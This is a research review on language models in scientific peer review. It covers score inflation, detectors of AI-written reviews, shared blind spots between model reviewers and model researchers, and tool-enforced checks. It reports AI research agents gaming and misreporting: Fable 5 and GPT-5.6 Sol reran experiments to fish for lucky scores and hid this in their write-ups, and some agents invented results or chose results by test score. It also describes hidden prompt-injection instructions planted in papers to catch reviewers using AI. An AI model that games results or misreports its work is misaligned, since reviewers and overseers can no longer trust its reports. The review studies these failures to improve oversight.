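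Average scores rose with the amount of AI involvement the detector found. Emi argues that if reviewers had used models only to express their own opinions, the averages would have been equal, so reviewers must have let the models judge the papers too. This doesn't follow, because the reviewers who relied most on AI may have been more lenient to begin with, or may have reviewed different papers.

It is also uncertain whether all 15,899 reviews were wholly machine-written. As a check, Pangram ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of the fully human ones as fully generated. This is good evidence that the detector rarely mislabels reviews written without AI, but it doesn't show how often it mistakes a heavily polished human review for a generated one. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors frequently made this kind of mistake.

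Estimates of AI use also depend heavily on the method. At ICML 2026, the organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a model insert particular phrases into a review. This caught about 1.5% of reviews under the ban on language models. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. In a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, Pangram's detector classified about 48% as at least partly machine-written. The hidden instructions could catch only people who gave the paper itself to a model, so 1.5% is too low.

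Models that score papers alone give much higher scores than people who use them. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews of ICLR 2025 papers, and it gave almost all of them a 6 or 7, regardless of quality. For papers written by people, its scores averaged 1.6 points above those of human reviewers, while the gap for real AI-assisted reviews was 0.24 points. Either the people using models corrected most of this leniency, or many of them never asked a model for a score.

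Newer models can be just as generous. On the 60 ICLR 2026 papers tested by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with a human average of 4.3. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models on 300 papers from the same conference and found that Gemini generally gave the most favourable scores, including fairly high ones for some rejected papers. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, so their scores carried some information, but a review's leniency depends partly on which model the reviewer uses.

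### Why the ICML trial found no inflation

The randomised trial at ICML 2026 is the strongest evidence against a large effect on approval. Papers had nearly the same scores and acceptance rates whether reviewers were allowed limited help from a model or none. Kim, Deng and colleagues also compared reviews of the same paper by people assigned to different policies. Across 940 papers, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6 (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

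This result is compatible with the 0.14 points found at ICLR 2024, which would be about 0.08 on ICML's shorter scale. The policy changed only some reviewers' behaviour. Pangram's detector classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written among people assigned to the ban and 35.4% among those allowed to use a model. If AI involvement raised a score by 0.08 points, this 13-percentage-point gap would change the average by only 0.01, far too little for the trial to detect. Reported use differed more, by 69 percentage points in the survey, but even that would change the average by only about 0.05, which is still within the confidence interval.

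The trial is good evidence that letting reviewers use a model to understand papers and polish their text does not raise scores much. It did not test the effect of asking the model for a verdict, because neither policy allowed that.

### Telling a missed fault from a tolerated one

Leniency towards weak papers fits either explanation. A reviewer might give a paper 5 instead of 3 because they never noticed a fatal flaw, or because they noticed it and decided it didn't matter.

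Area chairs' decisions come closer to isolating the standard for approval, because area chairs start from the reviewers' reports and don't have to find every fault themselves. Sharma and colleagues found that, among papers in the same field with similar average scores and similar disagreement among reviewers, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the area chair's summary appeared AI-assisted. Using a model may have made area chairs more generous, or generous area chairs may have been more likely to use one. The area chairs don't seem to have simply followed a model's advice, because when the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked for decisions, it accepted 19%, while the area chairs had accepted 46.5%.

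People can also look in the right place, apply a strict standard and still misunderstand what they see. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants had evidence of the hidden defect but misinterpreted it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into making the repair, so the difference does not show that longer inspection would have helped the others fix the defect.

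An experiment could test separately whether a model's review narrows referees' attention and whether it lowers their standards. Researchers would plant two serious faults in a paper and tell every referee about one of them. One group would receive no model review, a second would receive a list of critiques that omits the other fault, and a third would receive the same list with a favourable overall verdict. If referees with the list were less likely to find the omitted fault than those without it, the list would have narrowed their attention. The verdict would have lowered standards if the third group recommended acceptance more often than the second, despite the fault they had been told about.

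## Do model reviewers miss the errors that model researchers make?

Model reviewers miss many of the errors in model-generated research, meaning experiments that language-model agents have largely designed, run or written up. They may miss some of these errors because the reviewer and the researcher are similar models with similar weaknesses. But some of the most serious faults leave no trace in the paper, so a human referee with only the paper would miss them too.

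### How generated research goes wrong

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen. SDPO trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's gained nothing.

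Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. When their methods failed, the models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some metrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up.

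Owen and Bye don't consider the write-ups directly untrue. A referee could therefore check every sentence and still not learn that the reported gain was partly luck.

The write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the methods. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included SDPO, got the highest score by partly reimplementing it, and didn't mention SDPO either. Similar training could help a model reviewer here, because a reviewer also trained on SDPO might recognise the method.

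Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agents' papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap".

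The researchers checked the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The agents had begun with more attractive claims and dropped them when the results didn't support them. The tasks may explain the difference from Epoch AI's test. An agent that has to raise a numerical score can do so by luck, while these agents had to produce a paper that would satisfy a reviewer. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. But most of their complaints were about faults that any careful reader of the paper could see.

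### Traps for automated researchers

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two older systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for particular faults. They invented a task, classifying rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training. Because they controlled the task's data, they could also design it to expose those faults.

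One trap tested for data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. The researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the answers. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.5% in another. The researchers inspected these runs and found that it had used only part of the supplied data or made its own dataset, and hadn't looked at the answers. Its papers sometimes failed to disclose this.

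Another trap tested whether a system would use test scores to choose which result to report. Researchers are supposed to use the test set once, after they have made all their choices, because picking the best of several test scores rewards luck as well as quality. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose this candidate before the swap but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

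Neither system showed evidence of deliberately choosing a metric to make its results look better, but some choices were arbitrary. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed a particular one of two equally valid metrics first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric.

Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. Unreported attempts are still a problem, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in 2026. People also leave attempts unreported, but an agent can try many more versions in an afternoon.

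### What the auditor could not see

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect these faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the fault, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether it was present. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs of every experiment the system had run.

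| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

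Given only the paper, the model was essentially guessing, but this may be poor evidence of its ability. The systems rarely produced leakage or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers added these faults by hand. In their example of leakage, they altered the code and changed the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no clue to the fault, and even a perfect reviewer would have had to guess.

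The results with logs and code are encouraging, but the false alarms would cause trouble in practice. Suppose one project in ten has a given fault. Out of 1,000 projects, the model would correctly flag 78 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 others, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, cheap model by 2025 standards, and a current model would probably do better. But even a better model couldn't find a fault from the paper alone if the fault was only in the code.

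*Into the Unknown* (2026) raises the same problem for anyone who judges agents by their papers, because a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described.

### Eleven systems and seven missed errors

Litvak's test on psychology papers shows how much shared misses can limit what several reviewers find together. The 11 systems and settings missed between 29% and 70% of the 100 planted errors. If they had done so independently, the chance of an error escaping all of them would be the product of their miss rates:

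0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015.

We would expect about 0.015 errors out of 100 to get past every system, or fewer than one in 6,000, but seven did.

This calculation overstates how surprising the shared misses are, because some of the 11 systems are the same model at different reasoning settings and wouldn't be expected to miss errors independently. A fairer version keeps one system from each supplier: GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine and Reviewer3. Their miss rates multiply to about 0.02, so all five would miss about two errors in 100 if their misses were independent. All five missed at least seven, because seven errors were missed by every system. That is still more than expected, but by a much smaller margin than in the first calculation.

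Some errors are harder than others for every reviewer, so even this excess doesn't show that the models have similar blind spots. Suppose ten of the 100 errors are so well hidden that each system has a 3% chance of finding any given one. The chance that all 11 systems miss such an error is 0.97^11, or about 72%. About seven of the ten would then escape, even if the systems missed errors independently. The seven errors that actually escaped were all omissions, which are plausibly this hard to find.

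### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. It did not involve reviewing. The data from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, covered 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

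Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models agreed more on their wrong answers when they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A journal that buys model reviews from two leading companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

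The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and it does not measure how often that happens. It therefore does not mean that a model reviewer would overlook 60% of another model's errors.

Some of the agreement probably has ordinary causes. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, and a tempting option would attract people as well as models. In large question sets, some of the official answers may be wrong. Two good models that both answer such a question correctly will be counted as making the same error, and these questions will make up a growing share of the errors as models improve. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

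A reviewer also has to notice problems that nobody has pointed out, and it could miss one even if it would answer correctly when asked about it directly.

### A second opinion from another model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested models as reviewers, though on software and documents instead of experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean (short programs, technical tutorials and scripts for talks), then planted five errors in each. Claude reviewed the items in new sessions, without the conversation in which it had written them. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models also reviewed them.

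Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors found by both by the number found by at least one. Two Claude reviews overlapped by 52.2% on average. The overlap was 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Different models thus found more varied errors than repeated runs of one model. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific papers, however, different model reviewers still overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for human referees.

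A weak reviewer can look more independent than it is, because finding few errors lowers its overlap with other reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% of the errors on average and Claude found 27%. Even if Claude had found everything Gemini found, two such reviews would overlap by only 20 / 27, or 74%.

The total number of errors found is more useful to an editor. In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85. Two Claude reviews together found only 64. The difference between the two pairs is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons).

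On the 29 items for which all the reviews succeeded, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 82 of 145 errors, and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the second reviewer has to be a different model. GPT-5.4 may also be a better reviewer than Claude, whichever model wrote the material, which would explain part of the benefit of adding it.

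The mixed pair still shared many misses. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if they had worked independently, both would have missed about

150 × (94 / 150) × (86 / 150) ≈ 54.

They both missed 65. As in Litvak's test, the extra 11 may simply be hard errors.

Claude was not generally worse at reviewing its own work. It had the highest combined score for detection rate and precision (F1) on programs, but did worse than every other model on tutorials. Song did not test these differences statistically, and the scoring may have put Claude at a disadvantage, because a program matched critiques with the planted errors partly by looking for Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. The records of the Claude reviews are also incomplete, and Song excluded one run after finding most of its critiques written into the script that produced the data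 files.

Tests that use planted errors can't show how well a model reviewer finds the mistakes that a model researcher makes sincerely. Claude planted these errors, so it could recognise them as errors, at least when it wrote them. A model researcher doesn't recognise its sincere mistakes when it makes them, and a reviewer running on the same model might be much worse at finding them than at finding planted ones.

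### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others. It could make a model reviewer lenient even towards faults it has noticed.

Shared errors can also inflate scores without favouritism. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a second model grades the answers against its own. The grader is wrong on 25 questions. The first model is also wrong on 20 of these, and on 12 of the 20 it gives the same wrong answer as the grader. The grader marks those 12 answers as correct. It also marks the first model's answers to the other five questions as wrong, although they are correct. The first model therefore scores 67% (60 − 5 + 12) instead of 60%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this kind of inflation on both leaderboards. Models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, and some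 overrated models from their own company by more.

The best evidence against strong self-preference in reviewing comes from Kirgis and colleagues. Each of their agents could send its draft to another agent that ran the same model and saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the experts' main criticisms. For example, an expert wrote that the five personality traits in one study "appear hand-picked", and the model reviewer had also called them hand-picked and said they made for the friendliest possible test.

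The model reviewer was still too lenient. It mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents then gave all the problems about equal weight and responded to the worst by adding caveats. We also can't tell how well the reviewer distinguishes good papers from bad, since both papers were bad and the reviewer might have rejected any paper.

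The agents could also use three outside reviewing tools. One, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports even though their other reviews were much less favourable. If a model researcher can choose which review to pass on, a journal may see only the most lenient one.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared human and generated papers directly in *LLM-REVal*, and later updated the study with models from 2026. They took 100 real submissions to ICLR and had an agent running two DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. Three models then reviewed all the papers on a scale from 1 to 10, and a paper counted as accepted if its average score was at least 6.

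| Reviewer | Mean score, human papers | Mean score, generated papers | Human papers accepted | Generated papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The agent had predicted its results instead of running the experiments, so unsound generated papers can win acceptance from model reviewers.

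The table doesn't support the idea that models mainly favour papers from their own family. If they did, DeepSeek-V4-Pro should have shown the largest preference for papers written by DeepSeek models, but GPT-5.5 showed a larger difference in scores and Gemini 3.1 Pro a slightly larger difference in acceptances. The reviewers seem to favour something that generated papers have in common, and style is a likely candidate. The three reviewers also gave human papers higher scores after a model rewrote parts of them without changing their content.

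People did not seem to share the models' preference for generated papers. Li and colleagues asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science to compare 15 pairs of papers without knowing which were generated. In 30 judgements, they preferred the human paper 17 times and the generated paper, whose experiments nobody had run, 10 times, with three ties. This is weak evidence, because a gap of that size could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the pairs in which the models most favoured the generated paper, so the result may not apply to the rest.

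All three reviewers also gave lower scores to papers that expose a weakness or risk in AI systems than to papers proposing a new method, even when human referees had scored the two equally. The gap was 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.31 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Li and colleagues suspect that companies train their models to prefer positive content. If so, a panel of models from three companies would repeat this bias instead of cancelling it out.

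At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, AI systems served as both the main authors and the reviewers. Acceptances at such a conference can't show which errors both the AI authors and the AI reviewers missed unless people also check the papers for errors without seeing the AI reviews.

### Same model, same training or missing information

A model reviewer might overlook a model researcher's error because both run on the same model, because they run on different models trained on much the same material, or because the reviewer never received the information that would reveal the error. The remedy depends on the cause.

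If reviewers miss errors because they run on the same model as the researcher, a journal can easily solve the problem by choosing a different model. There is little evidence that sharing a model matters much on its own. Claude reviewed its own programs well, and a reviewer running on the same model as the agents rejected their papers. But nobody seems to have compared how well same-model and different-model reviewers catch a model researcher's honest mistakes.

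Switching models won't solve the problem if similar training is the cause. Models from different companies agree on some wrong answers and tend to rate papers about weaknesses poorly, and both patterns suggest that similar training is sometimes to blame. A journal would then need a reviewer without that training, such as a person who knows the field, or a test whose outcome doesn't depend on opinion.

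Missing information limits every reviewer, including people, and can look like a shared blind spot. Suppose generated papers contain 100 errors, 40 of which are visible only in the code and logs. Two model reviewers read only the papers, and each independently finds half of the 60 visible errors. Each therefore misses 70 errors. If all the errors were equally easy to see, we would expect the reviewers to miss 49 of the same errors, but they miss 55 of the same errors, the 40 hidden ones and 15 visible ones. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the two models have similar weaknesses.

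In this example, two reviewers who have only the papers find 45 errors, and adding more such reviewers could never raise the total above 60. A single reviewer who also has the code and logs finds 50, still catching half of the visible errors. For faults like the unreported reruns in Epoch AI's test, a journal would therefore gain more from asking for the logs than from getting another review of the paper alone. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the code and complete logs of any research an AI system has conducted on its own.

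The logs have to be complete, which is easier to ensure if software records every run than if the agent writes its own account. They will also be long, and few referees would read six days of an agent's work. A model could read them, perhaps even the model that did the research. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent delegated some work to other agents running the same model and had instructions to check what they reported. The researchers found five cases in which one of these agents had invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent had caught all five before the final draft.

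## Does making a reviewer run its checks improve its critiques?

Running a check helps a model reviewer find errors when the check provides something the model doesn't already have, such as the text of a cited paper. Otherwise the gain is small, and a strong model with short instructions finds about as many errors without running anything. Fixed checks may do more to reduce false alarms. Executable critiques should also take a person less time to confirm, but researchers have hardly measured this.

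The effect of checks depends largely on whether they are optional. The code-reviewing agents that Yang and colleagues tested could run code but rarely did. A pipeline can instead run the check on every paper, as Chen proposes for conferences.

### 357 errors in 30 preprints

In November 2026, Zubeldia and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of optional and enforced checks. They used 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all later than the training data of every model they used. Language models then planted errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as consistency between sections, with subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type.

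One paper, for example, reports a 200-fold speed-up that cut a computation from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered copy gives 6 minutes, although 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes. Another altered copy misquotes an earlier study's estimate of 14.3% as 16.5%. A reader can catch the wrong running time with a calculator, but has to open the earlier study to catch the misquotation.

The researchers spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper and left a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 177 errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning. Three models from different companies voted on whether each review had caught each error. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions, all about a single paper, and agreed with 127.

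They tested twelve systems, counting the same model with a different prompt as a separate system. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers in a single pass without tools, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download papers, also reviewed them with each prompt. The other four systems were three publicly available reviewers and Skepthical, the researchers' own system.

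### How Skepthical checks a paper

Skepthical runs four modules in parallel. In the mathematics module, a model extracts the paper's central equations and writes code to test them. A model from another company compares this code with the paper, in case the first model misread a sign or an exponent. Algebra software then tests whether the two sides of each equation are equal, and another program checks that the physical units agree.

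In the numbers module, two models from different companies list numerical statements and quote the passage that contains each one. The module keeps only the statements on which the two lists agree. Another model reads each number from the quoted passage without seeing what the first two reported. Fixed Python functions then do the arithmetic, such as adding up a table row and comparing the result with the printed total.

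The citation module selects up to ten important statements that rely on other papers, downloads those papers, and has a model judge whether they support the statements. It then does the same for up to three more statements that look suspicious. In the general module, several models read the whole paper without running anything.

### What instructions and tools each add

The four configurations of Claude Opus 4.7 make it possible to separate the effect of instructions from the effect of tools.

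| Instructions | Tools | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | None | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| One sentence | Claude Code | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Full | None | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Full | Claude Code | 61.0% | 73.3% |

With the one-sentence request, Claude found fewer errors with tools than without them. On the astrophysics papers, it read each paper and replied without writing any scripts. The full instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate by 32 percentage points on astrophysics and 39 on machine learning. With those instructions, it also wrote scripts to check the astrophysics papers.

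The scripts cannot explain most of that gain, because the full instructions also raised detection by 17 and 28 points when Claude had no tools. Claude Code wrote only 21 scripts of more than one line for the 60 astrophysics copies, so most of its reviews included no such script. It never used the algebra software, although the instructions encouraged it to.

Comparing the two rows with full instructions gives a better estimate of what the tools added, about eight points on astrophysics papers and one on machine-learning papers. The astrophysics gain came from errors that a calculation can expose. Detection rose by 12 points for numerical errors and 16 for mathematical ones. On machine-learning papers, it rose by two points for numerical errors and fell by seven for mathematical ones, and both changes could be due to chance. These papers contained fewer equations, and Claude without tools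 already found 78% of their mathematical errors, compared with 55% in astrophysics, so there was less left for the tools to find.

The choice of model mattered more than the tools did. With the one-sentence request and no tools, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Claude Code with full instructions found only slightly more than GPT-5.5.

### Forced retrieval and citation errors

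Claude Code could have downloaded the papers that the astrophysics preprints cited, but it never did. Skepthical had to download them, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors, compared with at most 26.7% for any of the other eleven systems. This is the strongest evidence for requiring a reviewer to run a check instead of making the check optional.

Retrieval probably explains only part of Skepthical's lead, however. The researchers had Claude trace the detections to individual modules, and it credited the citation module with 11 of the 21 citation errors that Skepthical found. The other ten appeared only elsewhere in the reviews. The citation module usually missed errors because it had never selected the altered statement for checking. The mathematics module, which checks algebra, identified only seven of the 31 mathematical errors found, while the numbers module identified 27 of 36.

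On machine-learning papers, Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each found 57.8% with full instructions and no tools. Someone who knew the field could have spotted 14 of the 45 errors from memory, compared with four of 45 in astrophysics. One such error credited a famous method to the wrong paper. The models also did better in machine learning than in astrophysics on citation errors that seemed to require opening the cited paper, which suggests that they knew more of the machine-learning literature. Requiring a reviewer to retrieve cited papers should therefore help most in fields whose literature the models know least.

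Skepthical's overall lead also depends on the instructions its competitors receive. In a further test, GPT-5.5 had no tools and received 471 words of instructions that named the four types of error and gave a brief example of each. It found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, compared with 70.6% and 76.7% for Skepthical. In astrophysics, Skepthical still found many more of the citation errors, but GPT-5.5 found more of the numerical and mathematical errors. Skepthical cost $2.41 a paper and took about 24 minutes, while a single pass with the full instructions cost 55 cents on average and took about two minutes.

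An editor who wants to catch more errors should therefore start with a strong model and clear instructions, then add checks that bring in outside evidence. Combining systems could also help. Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, and Claude Code with full instructions caught 26.7%. The errors one system caught were almost unrelated to those the other caught, so together they would find about 60%.

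### False alarms on clean papers

Fewer than 9% of each system's critiques of the clean astrophysics copies were clearly false, except for two small open models. On the machine learning copies, the rate was 11.5 to 22.7% for the three general models with full instructions and below 10% for the other systems, again excluding the small open models. These rates are mostly lower than the one in six that people found in earlier studies, partly because Zubeldia and colleagues left out tentative critiques and did not count ambiguous ones as false.

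Critiques of mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of those in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of general critiques. A referee should work through a model's objection to an equation before passing it on.

The strongest argument for Skepthical may be its low false-alarm rate, which was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with the short instructions found nearly as many errors, but 17.1% of its critiques in astrophysics and 21.4% in machine learning were false. There are also ways to lower the rate without running checks. GPT-5.5 with the full instructions and no tools had a rate of 3.4% in astrophysics, though 13.0% in machine learning.

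The comparison may also favour Skepthical, because the researchers used its own mathematics module to decide which mathematical critiques were false. A Skepthical critique that had already passed the module's checks would probably pass them again, while a correct critique from another system could fail if the module misread the equation. Nobody checked the false-alarm decisions by hand.

### Fixed steps in other systems

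Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, tested enforced checks on 96 research projects that AI agents had produced. Their system, ReAgent, lists the claims in a project's report and looks for the code behind each one, then runs the experiments. They compared it with Codex, running on the same model, GPT-5.4. In 28 of the projects, the code contradicted the report or had a fault such as data leakage. ReAgent identified 23 of these and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. Codex identified 19 and wrongly flagged 47. (These counts follow from the published percentages.)

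ReAgent reached these verdicts by comparing the report with the code before running anything, so its advantage came from the fixed procedure, not from running the code. Running the code alone would have missed some faults. Of the 33 projects whose published numbers could be reproduced, eight still had one of these faults in their code, and ReAgent caught seven of the eight in its reading stage.

The *FactReview* system also gets much of its advantage over Codex from fixed rules. Yue and colleagues compared the two on 300 papers, using GPT-5.5 and the same budget for both. FactReview wrongly endorsed 6.8% of the claims that had a known problem, and Codex endorsed 15.3%. FactReview uses a fixed-rule program to turn the evidence into a verdict. When a language model applied the same rules to the same evidence instead, wrong endorsements rose to 12.4%. Running the papers' code made a smaller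 difference. On the 28 papers that came with code, wrong endorsements rose from 6.5% to 8.0% when FactReview did not run the code.

FactReview also endorsed a smaller share of sound claims than Codex did (77.6% compared with 81.7%). A referee who uses such a system gets fewer false reassurances but has more claims left to resolve.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A reviewer can also supply code without running it. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short Python and Java programs in November 2026. The models gave either a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation and a corrected program. In an earlier study, Jin and Chen found that also asking for the explanation and corrected program made models reject many more correct programs.

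In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed a program meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It explained that the program would change the inputs 35 and 21 to 14 and 21, then repeat those values forever. Its corrected program returned 7, the right answer. A programmer can confirm this critique by running both versions on 35 and 21.

The models accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when they gave only a verdict, and 0.8% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Detection hardly improved because the models already rejected almost all buggy programs, but the extra work produced useful evidence. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the available tests 93.1% of the time, and other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug.

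The models also rejected more correct programs, though how many more depends on which programs really were correct. Farrag found that one set of published tests defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded had passed, including 252 labelled buggy. Further checks found faults in 79 supposedly correct programs, and in many cases a model that rejected the program had already named the fault. With the corrected labels, asking for an explanation and a fix raised wrong rejections from 3.7% to 5.9%.

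Reviewers that were allowed to run code did not always run a useful check. In a separate test, Codex running GPT-6.2 Astra used commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it ran only its own fix in place of the submitted program. That can show that the fix works, but not that the original program fails. Codex accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct. A journal that requires executable critiques should therefore also require evidence that the test fails on the submitted code.

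### Turning reviewers' comments into tests

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, applied this standard to people's comments on real software changes. For each usable comment, GPT-5.2 wrote a test that had to fail on the original code and pass once the programmers had fixed the problem. For example, one reviewer had warned that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash if given a plain list containing the number 1. The test gives the function that list and checks that it returns "False".

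The researchers started with 1,313 comments. A model kept 595 that described a specific, verifiable problem, and GPT-5.2 produced a working test for 481 of these. A coding agent then tried to fix each problem using only the human comment, and the researchers kept the 234 tests that its fixes passed. Only 42 of those tests run the code, while the other 192 inspect its text, for instance by looking for a particular name.

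Many of the discarded comments were questions or thanks, so these numbers do not mean that people can test only a few of their criticisms. But GPT-5.2 could see the repaired code when it wrote the tests. A referee reviewing a new paper has no repaired version to consult, so writing such tests would probably be harder during a real review.

A test that inspects the text can also require one particular solution. In another case, a reviewer wanted a database field to hold text of any length. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested raising the limit, and it failed because the test looked for the name of the unlimited field type. Zhang and colleagues defend this result because only the human reviewer's solution removes the problem completely. However, the test measures which solution a reviewer proposes as well as whether it finds the problem.

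Individual tools passed 20 to 32% of the tests, and all four together passed 41.5%. These are low scores for matching criticisms that people had raised, but they are weak evidence about precision, because tests built from one group's criticisms don't count valid points that the group missed. When two of the researchers inspected 92 of the tools' comments, they considered 84% useful.

### How long it takes to confirm a critique

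Yue and colleagues ran the most relevant timed study, with ten graduate students who had reviewed papers before. Three different students reviewed each of 36 papers, one working alone, one with a report from Codex and one with a report from FactReview. Students working alone found an average of 5.6 known problems in 95.6 minutes. Those with Codex's report found 7.1 in 33.7 minutes, and those with FactReview's found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. The times include reading the report and checking its evidence.

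This is one of the few experiments to count the problems people find with and without a 2026 model, and the gain is large. But the list of known problems began with claims that FactReview itself had extracted, which probably helped its users, although people checked the list and added to it. The experiment counted only problems on that list, so it does not show whether students also passed on false alarms. Students may have saved some of the time by trusting the report.

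The study also cannot show how much time executable evidence saves, because at most 12 of the 36 papers came with code, and the report's evidence also included quoted passages and earlier publications. Measuring that would require giving people the same critiques, some of them false, with and without a runnable test, and timing how long they take to judge each one correctly.

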